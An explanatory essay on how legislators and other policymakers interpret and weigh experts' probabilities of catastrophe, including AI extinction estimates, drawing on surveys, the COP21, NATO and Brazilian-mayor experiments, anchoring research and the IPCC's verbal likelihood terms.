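# How Legislators Interpret and Use Experts' Subjective Probabilities of Catastrophe

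## What these probabilities are and how they reach a legislature

Experts on artificial intelligence, pandemics and climate sometimes tell lawmakers how likely a disaster is. The figure is usually a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes an event will happen. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is most often given as a percentage. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but humanity has never gone extinct, so an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is reporting a judgement. Legislators, meaning elected members of a parliament, congress or state assembly, have to decide how much weight to give that judgement and whether to pass a law because of it.

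### From a belief to a number

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new strain of flu will reach the country by the end of March. An interviewer offers a virologist a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the strain arrives by that date. The other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. With 20 red balls in the urn she prefers to bet on the flu, with 60 she prefers the urn, and with 40 she has no preference, so her subjective probability is 40%. A colleague who has read the same papers may arrive at 25% without either of them having made a mistake.

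Read as a subjective probability, "10%" means that the expert considers the event about as likely as drawing a red ball at random from 100 balls, ten of which are red. It does not mean that a tenth of humanity will die or that a tenth of experts expect the disaster.

Many people who give figures for AI never went through such a procedure. Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that no standard method exists, and that each estimate depends on the person's own assumptions about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to align with human intentions and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios repeated the remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide for general readers.

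A forecast of rain tomorrow can be checked within a day. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. After a few hundred forecasts, we can also check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, it rained on about 70% of the days when she forecast a 70% chance.

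Today's legislators will have left office long before anyone can check a forecast of extinction by 2100, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Survival would do little to show whether an expert who said 10% was more accurate than one who said 1%, since both thought survival more likely. Choosing between a bet on extinction and a bet on a draw from an urn is also hypothetical, because nobody could collect if extinction happened.

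Researchers can score forecasts about nearer events. Grey and Segerie describe a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best AI model would solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50.3%. In the next round the forecasters again guessed too low, although Steinhardt's own prediction for the mathematics test was good, with the result at the 41st percentile of the range he had given. These misses are a reason to distrust narrow forecasts of AI progress, but they cannot show whether a 10% chance of extinction is too high or too low, because that risk also depends on how people use the technology and respond to its dangers.

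### Event, time span and conditions

AI researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is imprecise because "comparable" can cover different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three that are often grouped together. In human extinction, no humans are left alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while people stay numerous and prosperous.

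An expert might give 4% to extinction, 3% to collapse and 8% to disempowerment. She would answer 4% to a senator who asks about extinction, but between 8% and 15% to a senator who asks for her p(doom), meaning the probability of at least one of these outcomes. It is 15% if the outcomes never coincide, and 8% if extinction and collapse occur only in futures that also count as disempowerment. The two senators may compare her answers and conclude that she changed her mind.

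Grey and Segerie point out that many experts also leave out the time span. This matters because a 10% risk in each decade, given survival until then, amounts to a risk of about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, shows what a fully stated question looks like. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how probable it was that a catastrophe linked to AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a span of five years. It gave three dates and two conditions. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The panel's organisers published the median expert's answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

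| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The largest figure is 125 times the smallest, but this gap could exist even if the experts all agreed. A legislator who hears only "10%" doesn't learn that the figure assumes rapid progress. If an expert accepted the 2100 figures and gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance, her overall probability would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

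The estimate changes even more when the question describes a different event. When the panel asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, the median expert answered 62%. A speaker could call either event an "AI catastrophe".

The panel's 10% is also not equivalent to a p(doom) of 10%, and neither number sets an upper or lower limit on the other. Survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might well rebuild, in which case none of the three outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki define would have happened. A gradual loss of human control could be permanent without killing anybody.

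The exact wording of a question can determine the answer, even for an event only a few years off. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The organisers did not count this because the models had already been released.

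One survey can also yield several figures, any of which an advocate could truthfully quote to a committee. In 2023, researchers asked AI scientists how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Grey and Segerie quote 14.4%, the mean for a version of the question that covered only the next 100 years.

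The organisers of a public event at Harvard later asked their audience an adapted version of that question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely causes of the gap between the two results, including a self-selected audience, two years of AI progress, and the organisers' addition of a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". That word probably made the question about a world where nobody intervenes. A legislature deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether an expert's estimate assumes that nobody will.

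### The routes

Testimony is the most open route. An expert before a committee can state the event, the period and the conditions, and a member who finds the figure unclear can ask about it. Members do not always ask for a figure. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics, a less formal setting than a hearing. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article on the website of Representative Dave Min, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, and that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. The article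 contains no percentages, and Atkinson's answer would fit a private estimate of either one in a million or 20%.

Senator Bernie Sanders called a private, bipartisan briefing for 16 September 2026, with Hinton among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). In such a meeting, an expert can explain what a probability covers. But without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether anyone gave a probability or how the senators interpreted it.

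Much expert advice reaches politicians through staff, who summarise it in a memo. In *why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury describes what happens to percentages along the way. Officials write a "submission", the paper that puts a decision to a minister. Senior officials or the Private Office, the civil servants who run the minister's office, must clear it before the minister sees it. The former adviser writes that a raw percentage "will likely be intercepted" at this stage and sent back to its author as too technical. If it does reach the minister, the minister probably won't know what to do with it. The former adviser recalls working with ministers who could not read a graph properly.

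This is one practitioner's testimony. The writer names no minister or paper and does not count how often clearance removed a figure. The writer also has a stake in the matter, because the essay was a prize entry and the writer heads the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which runs forecasting workshops for government teams. The account is also specific to UK ministers, who normally sit in Parliament but read submissions as heads of departments, with layers of civil servants between them and the expert. A backbench MP or a US senator works with a much smaller staff and can telephone the expert directly.

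Even on this account, a probability may shape the advice a minister reads without appearing in it. The former adviser thinks most of a number's value comes when two people in the same room find that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. A researcher who searched ministers' papers for percentages would miss that influence.

Official risk reports and the expert assessments behind them can give more detail than a memo, but they do not always put a probability on each danger. For example, Grey and Segerie reproduce a chart from the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment by the research organisation RAND. The chart compares threats using ovals of different sizes, and according to its note, their placement is qualitative. A reader can learn from it that one hazard looks graver than another, but not how likely either is.

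Campaigners choose which probabilities to publicise, and sometimes they publicise none. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts signed it. The statement gave no probability, which may have helped, because scientists who put the risk at 1% and scientists who put it at 50% could both sign. Other campaigners collect probabilities. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, is one of the sources that Grey and Segerie cite for their list of individual p(doom) figures, which range from zero to near certainty.

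The press reaches legislators and their voters at the same time, and members of Congress can react within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported such a reaction to warnings by Anthropic insiders. Figures can also change as they are passed along. Axios gives the p(doom) of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, as 99.99%, while Grey and Segerie give 99.9%, though he may have said both on different occasions. The two figures look similar, but the second implies a chance of avoiding doom that is ten times as high, at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

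### Whom researchers have studied

Few experiments have shown elected legislators a probability of catastrophe. Researchers have worked more with other policymakers, meaning anyone involved in public decisions, including ministers, negotiators and officials. The table ranks the main groups by how similar they are to sitting legislators, based first on whether they hold elected office and then on how much their work resembles lawmaking.

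| Group | What they share with legislators | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | They are legislators | The UK surveys tested textbook statistics, with no catastrophe and no decision to make |
| Mayors | They win elections and answer to voters for what they spend | They run an administration, and rarely decide on national law or global dangers |
| Climate negotiators | They bargain over the text of agreements on a long-term danger, under political instructions | Most are appointed specialists who already know the climate projections |
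| National security officials | They judge rare and severe threats on thin evidence | They are appointed, and many assess evidence for a living |
| Aid officials | They commit public money on the strength of expert estimates | They are appointed, and a later evaluation can often check the estimates they use |

The order would change if similarity of task mattered more than similarity of office. Climate negotiators deal with the kind of long-range forecast that legislators hear about AI, whereas the MPs surveyed answered questions about coin tosses. Mayors and security officials differ from legislators in different ways, so a habit found in both groups is better evidence about legislators than a habit found in just one.

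The MPs' results are still useful because they come from legislators themselves. Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, describes two surveys that asked MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which is 25%. In 2011, 40% of 97 MPs answered correctly in face-to-face interviews, and in the winter of 2021–22, 52% of 101 MPs did so online. Because the samples are small, Masters puts the plausible range for the later figure at 41% to 61% and thinks an improvement between the two surveys is likely but not certain.

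The later survey also included a harder question that is closer to the problem of p(doom). MPs were told the false-positive rate of a test for a virus and asked how likely a person with a positive result was to be infected. The correct answer was "Not enough information to know", because the likelihood also depends on how common the virus is and how often the test misses it. Only 16% of MPs chose this answer. A bare "10% chance of doom" also leaves out information needed to interpret it, and the survey result gives some reason to doubt that most members would notice this unprompted. However, a multiple-choice question about a virus test is weak evidence of what a member would ask an expert in person.

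The general public is easier to study than legislators but is an imperfect substitute for them. The Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022) put the coin question to 2,001 UK adults, and one in four got it right, about half the rate among MPs. Experiments on ordinary citizens may therefore overstate how often legislators get the arithmetic wrong. They reveal less about how legislators weigh a number that has no agreed right answer when their party and voters are watching.

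## How policymakers weigh an expert's number against their own belief

A legislator who hears an expert put the chance of catastrophe at 10% usually already has some belief about the danger, even if she has never put a number on it. The probability she held beforehand is called her prior, and changing it in response to new information is called updating. Two committee members who hear the same witness and trust him equally can still end up with different probabilities because they started with different priors.

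### The weight on advice

Researchers summarise updating with the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance between the prior and the offered number that the receiver moves. If w stands for that weight, then

new belief = prior + w × (offered number − prior)

Suppose a senator puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, and a witness tells her it is 10%. If she gives his figure a weight of 0.3, she moves 0.3 of the 9 percentage points between them, or 2.7 points, and ends at 3.7%. With a weight of 0 she would ignore the witness, with 0.5 she would average the two numbers, and with 1 she would adopt his. To measure the weight, a researcher asks for her probability before and after the testimony, then divides the change by the gap between her first answer and the witness's number.

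A low weight need not be a mistake. The economists Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, set out the weight that makes a person's beliefs as accurate as possible, provided that the uncertainty in both numbers follows a bell curve:

w = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the offered number)

Variance here measures how far off each number might be. If the senator thinks her own guess and the witness's estimate are equally uncertain, the best weight for his estimate is 0.5. A weight of 0.3 makes sense if she believes the variance of his estimate is a little more than twice that of hers. If she overrates her own knowledge, she will give his estimate too little weight. For example, if the two are equally uncertain but she puts her own variance at a quarter of his, she will give his estimate a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

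The 3.7% result also depends on measuring distance in percentage points, which is questionable for rare events. The usual alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of about −4.60, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.20. Moving 30% of the way from the first to the second gives −4.60 + 0.3 × 2.40 = −3.88, or a probability of about 2.0%.

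The gap between the two methods widens as the prior shrinks. Here are three senators who all hear 10% and all give it a weight of 0.3:

| Prior | New belief, measured in percentage points | New belief, measured in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3.0% | 0.003% |

When policymakers combine an expert's probability with their own in percentage points, their prior belief hardly matters once it is small. A senator who starts at 0.0001% ends up in almost the same place as a colleague who starts at 0.1%. If they combine the probabilities in log-odds instead, she stays far more sceptical than he does. This is closer to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, under which new information multiplies a person's starting odds, which is the same as adding to their log-odds.

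The choice of scale also affects how stubborn a legislator appears. If a senator hears a witness say 10% and raises her own estimate from 1% to 2%, she has given the witness's number a weight of 0.11 in percentage points but 0.29 in log-odds. A researcher who measured only percentage points might report that the testimony hardly influenced her, even though she doubled her estimate of the risk.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

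The fullest experiment on this kind of updating among policymakers took place at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues report interviews with 217 attendees from more than 100 countries in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. They describe more than half as active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation, but their table of the sample lists 104 negotiators, slightly under half. The rest were other policymakers "from different communities". The questionnaire's roles included campaigner, academic and journalist, so some of them may have had little part in public decisions.

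Interviewers first asked each respondent how likely it was that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, or more than 4°C if countries carried out the pledges they had made before the conference. These answers were the priors. The median respondent gave only an 8% chance to staying below 2°C. The conference later adopted a target of "well below 2°C". Only 18% of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled everyone else's.

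The interviewer then showed respondents a path for global emissions that was roughly constant after 2030, and a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for that path. Respondents gave their four probabilities again, this time assuming emissions would follow that path.

About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues combined the gaps in the four ranges into a single distance from the forecast. The average respondent's distance fell from 0.41 to 0.32, a little over a fifth. After seeing the chart, people's answers were still closer to their own priors than to the models' forecast.

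For comparison, the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment in Rotterdam in May 2016 with business students playing delegates in a simulated negotiation. The paper gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in others. The students had prepared for months and started from similar priors, but 25% of them adopted the forecast almost exactly, and as a group they ended closer to it than the policymakers did.

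Bosetti and colleagues argue that it was rational for anyone who was not a climate scientist and had no private information about the models to adopt the forecast. That standard is demanding because the spread of a set of models does not capture every way in which all of them could be wrong. Still, the respondents had good reason to move their estimates much closer to the forecast, since they saw the combined output of 30 models and were asked to answer "based on the projections". A legislator who hears one person's p(doom) has much weaker grounds for giving up her prior, so she could more easily defend giving that number little weight.

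#### The three charts

The researchers also varied the chart. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

- a box covering the central 90% of the models' projections, with a line at the mean
- the same box, with a dot for every model whose projection fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

Policymakers who saw a chart with a dot for every model were more likely to move their estimates closer to the forecast than those who saw the plain box. Adding dots only for the outlying models made no difference. People rated the three charts as equally credible, and the students' responses did not differ between charts.

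The full set of dots helped in every range except the one above 4°C, which is the catastrophic range and the one most like the risks in this debate. That range also had the largest share of policymakers, 30%, who left their probability unchanged. Someone designing a chart for legislators might reasonably use all the dots to explain what is likely to happen, but the Paris results give no reason to expect this to change minds about the worst outcome. The overall benefit was statistically significant when measured by how often people moved closer to the forecast in each range, but not on other measures, such as the total distance across all four ranges.

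#### Why the policymakers moved so little

Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations, and their data cannot fully separate them.

Confidence is the simplest explanation for how policymakers weigh a forecast against their own belief. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median policymaker rated their confidence in their prior at 5, and the median student at 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, those with more confidence stayed further from the forecast. This fits the formula for the best weight, under which people should give a forecast less weight if they believe their own guess is precise.

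Among the negotiators, however, confidence made no difference. Negotiators who were unsure of their priors still ended further from the forecast than equally unsure students or other policymakers. The authors suggest that a negotiator may be reluctant, consciously or not, to state a probability at odds with her country's position. If so, the answers partly measure what people were willing to tell an interviewer, and a negotiator could have privately accepted the forecast. Legislators also have positions to protect, and they usually speak in public. One reason to doubt the authors' explanation is that negotiators' priors did not differ from other attendees', whereas one might expect a difference if those priors reflected their governments' positions.

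The remaining explanation is that some respondents answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The interviewer told them to take the emissions path as given, but a respondent who thought the path unrealistic may have kept estimating how warm the world would actually get. Her answer would then stay near her prior belief even if she trusted every model on the chart.

This possibility points to a weakness in the design. The opening question did not specify emissions after 2030 and the later one did, so the "before" and "after" probabilities are for different events. The weight on advice has a clear meaning only when both probabilities are for the same event. Some of the apparent stubbornness in Paris could therefore be a sensible difference between two forecasts. The same confusion can arise in a hearing if a witness assumes rapid AI progress and the legislator does not.

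A small survey about AI also suggests that people who know a subject change their estimates less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey, matched 89 people's answers from before and after the talk. Their mean probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them chose the same answer band both times. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

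The study had no comparison group for its self-selected audience, and one of its two authors, Nate Soares, was also the speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also cannot provide a weight on advice, because the audience heard a case and a discussion, not a single number they could move towards. If the pattern did hold in a legislature, testimony would change the minds of members new to the issue more than those of members on the committee that had been studying it.

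### Overconfidence among security officials

If misplaced confidence keeps people close to their priors, it matters how well policymakers judge the limits of their own knowledge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this with 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. The officials were attending four institutions for advanced military education, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The surveys produced 63,130 judgements.

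The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have received for answering 50% to every question. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true. But their numbers were too extreme, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

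One of two experiments Friedman embedded in the surveys tested a very short form of training. Before starting, a random group of officials spent an average of two minutes reading a page that explained, with a graph of the evidence, that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read the page, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers. Even the trained group did worse on average than a person who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

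The other experiment tested whether officials tend to believe whatever a question proposes. For example, half of the officials might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false.

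A committee chair who asks a member how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2050 could run into the same bias. The member may give a higher number than she would imply if asked how likely the world is to reach 2050 without such a catastrophe. Asking both questions would show whether her answers are consistent.

Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes they think likely as "closer to 60 percent than 90 percent", and unlikely ones as closer to 40% than 10%. He extends this advice to estimates they receive from others. It suits statements like those in his surveys, where about a third of those rated at 10% turned out to be true. It would be a poor rule for estimates of extinction risk, because a legislator who applied it would raise a witness's 10% to around 40% even though no record shows that such events happen more often than experts expect. The study does give her reason to be less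 confident in her own first guess.

The officials Friedman surveyed differ from legislators. Many were officers at about the rank of colonel, and they answered quickly, without the drafting and review of a formal assessment. Slower work may make forecasts underconfident instead of overconfident. Friedman cites an analysis in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were too cautious overall. The main reason to expect overconfidence among legislators is that it was so widespread in the surveys. It appeared in all 19 groups that took part, among civilians as well as soldiers, and at about the same level in 775 people recruited online for one of the surveys.

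### Elected officials who changed their minds

Hjort and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities to study people who had to win elections, a group that neither the Paris nor the NATO study focused on. Their results are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to inform politicians.

In their experiment on beliefs, 764 officials from 579 municipalities used a tablet in private during breaks at the confederation's conferences. Almost half were mayors, 6% were vice-mayors and 26% were municipal councillors, so about four in five held elected office. The rest were municipal secretaries, whom mayors appoint. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipalities. The researchers then offered each of them the result of a real evaluation, from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and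 asked for a new estimate.

On average, the officials gave about one-third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to their prior beliefs. They gave a weight of 0.37 to the first study they saw and 0.26 to the second, which makes sense because they had already learned something from the first. Each official also had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them to learn a study's result. They offered 45 on average, worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate.

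The average hides very different people:

| Response to the study | Weight on advice | Share of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the result | below 0 | 15% |
| Did not move | 0 | 28% |
| Moved part of the way | between 0 and 1 | 43% |
| Moved past the result | above 1 | 13% |

Some of this variety comes from the tablet, which accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. An official whose belief rose from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times and appeared not to have changed her mind. But rounding is unlikely to explain every unchanged estimate, and an expert addressing a council can expect some listeners to ignore her number and others to overreact to it.

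Hjort and colleagues found little sign that electoral pressure affected how mayors updated their beliefs. Mayors who could not run again, and those who had won by wide margins, gave the evidence about as much weight as other mayors did. Officials did not respond more strongly to good news about the programme than to bad news. They gave more weight to larger studies, though the extra weight was apparently less than the difference in size warranted.

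The researchers' other experiment examined whether a change in policymakers' beliefs alters what their governments do. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group had sent reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

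This is good evidence that elected politicians can believe a research finding and act on it, but it does not show that the numbers alone persuaded them. The session may have worked partly by drawing mayors' attention to tax collection, or because a trusted organisation appeared to recommend the letters.

A probability of catastrophe is also harder to act on. The mayors learned the measured effects of policies that other governments had tried. Sending a letter is cheap, and a mayor can see the extra revenue before the next election. A legislator who acts on a 10% chance of disaster may impose large costs now, and if no disaster follows, she will never know whether her law prevented one. A weight of one-third is a reasonable guess at how far a politician might move towards good evidence on a practical question, but nobody has shown that it applies to an expert's judgement about extinction.

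### The first figure heard

The people described so far were held back by their own initial estimates. Psychologists call this anchoring, but they use the word at least as often for the pull of a number that happens to come first. In a famous experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 65 gave higher answers, although the number had no bearing on the question.

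Anchoring can make a legislator underreact to a witness if she anchors on her own prior, or overreact to the first witness if she anchors on the first figure she hears. The danger of overreacting is probably greatest when she has no firm prior. Suppose a member with no view of her own starts from the first witness's number and gives the next witness's number a weight of 0.3. She ends at 7.3% if she hears 10% and then 1%, but at 3.7% if she hears them in the opposite order, so the order of the witnesses nearly doubles her estimate.

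To measure anchoring on a prior belief, researchers must ask for that belief before offering any number. They measure anchoring on a first figure by randomly giving people either a high or a low number and comparing the two groups' answers.

Nobody appears to have run that second test on elected politicians with the probability of a catastrophe. The closest experiments either studied politicians without asking for their initial estimates, or asked for initial estimates from people who were not politicians.

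Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They found that politicians were at least as prone as other people to several common errors. In one problem, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. According to the study's online supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the MPs chose the risky response when the wording emphasized gains and 80% when it emphasized losses, a shift similar to that among citizens (36% to 71%). MPs were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a policy described as the existing one, which resembles anchoring on a starting point. None of the tasks gave MPs a number before asking them for an estimate.

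The political scientist Barbara Vis reviewed the wider research in *Heuristics and Political Elites' Judgment and Decision Making* (2019). She found evidence that political elites judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and possibly by how well it fits a stereotype. She concluded that researchers otherwise still knew relatively little about which mental shortcuts politicians use and when. A legislator who relies on remembered examples could easily take a pandemic seriously but struggle to do the same for human extinction, whatever probabilities experts give.

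Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* compared elected councillors from 27 Dutch municipalities with university students. Both groups tended to judge that a woman described as a stereotypical feminist was more likely to be a bank employee active in the feminist movement than to be a bank employee at all, which is impossible because every feminist bank employee is a bank employee. The students made this error slightly more often. Vis and Stolwijk also describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch members of parliament were less prone than students to give very small odds too much weight. That result hints at how legislators treat a small probability once they accept it, but it doesn't show whether the first number they hear affects which probability they accept.

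The best evidence that an initial number influences people in government comes from public managers and employees. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues surveyed 1,221 of them in the United Kingdom. The tasks were to set a deadline for answering citizens' emails and to rate an employee's performance, and in both, people's answers shifted towards an initial number. These routine office decisions by unelected staff are very different from a vote on a national law, but they show that people who work in government are also susceptible to this effect.

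*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 732 participants, suggests that an initial number changes how widely people spread their beliefs and how lopsided that spread is, as well as their best guess. Catastrophes lie at the far end of such a spread, so a first figure could change how much probability a legislator gives the worst case even if it barely moved what she thought most likely. The participants were not politicians, however.

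Nagtegaal and colleagues also found that asking people to write down two reasons why the initial number might be wrong reduced its influence, although how well this worked depended on the task. A committee clerk could ask members to do the same after the first witness gives a probability, or could collect members' own estimates before anyone testifies. Writing down an estimate beforehand would protect a member from being anchored by the first witness's number, but she might then hold too firmly to her own.

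## Whether the risk is put in words or in numbers

A legislator can compare an expert's probability with her own only if the expert states it as a number. Many experts prefer words such as "unlikely" or "possible", which sound modest and are easier for a group to endorse. But people who agree on a word can have very different probabilities in mind.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

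Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, their answers ranged from 1:4 (20%) to 4:1 (80%). Suppose a reader had a prior of 5% and gave the estimate a weight of 0.3, meaning she moved 30% of the way from her prior to the estimate. She would end at 9.5% if she took the phrase to mean 20%, and at 27.5% if she took it to mean 80%.

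Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart assigning numbers to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they wanted writers to stop adding adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct" to it. By this rule, a witness who calls human extinction "possible" tells a committee only that he doesn't rule it out.

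Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the chart. One thought it gave language a false exactness. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and conceded that the poets had a point, because many readers will take away only a general impression however carefully a writer defines his terms. A later survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found broad agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

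### How readers misplace the IPCC's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, adopted a scale like Kent's. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave its authors common rules for describing uncertainty, and the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* in the following assessment kept the same likelihood terms. (The IPCC expresses its confidence in the underlying evidence separately.)

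Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand these terms. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence.

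| Term | IPCC's range | Median reading with no range in the sentence | Median reading with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | not tested | not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not tested | not tested |

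Readers misread the terms for low probabilities most. When the sentence didn't include a numerical range, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability, which was more than three times the 10% upper limit for "very unlikely". About half the readers gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%, whether or not they could look up the definition in the table.

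Some of this confusion may come from the test sentences. To get enough examples of terms for low probabilities, Budescu and colleagues reworded several IPCC statements, which produced double negatives such as a claim that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives might answer 90% instead of 10%. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

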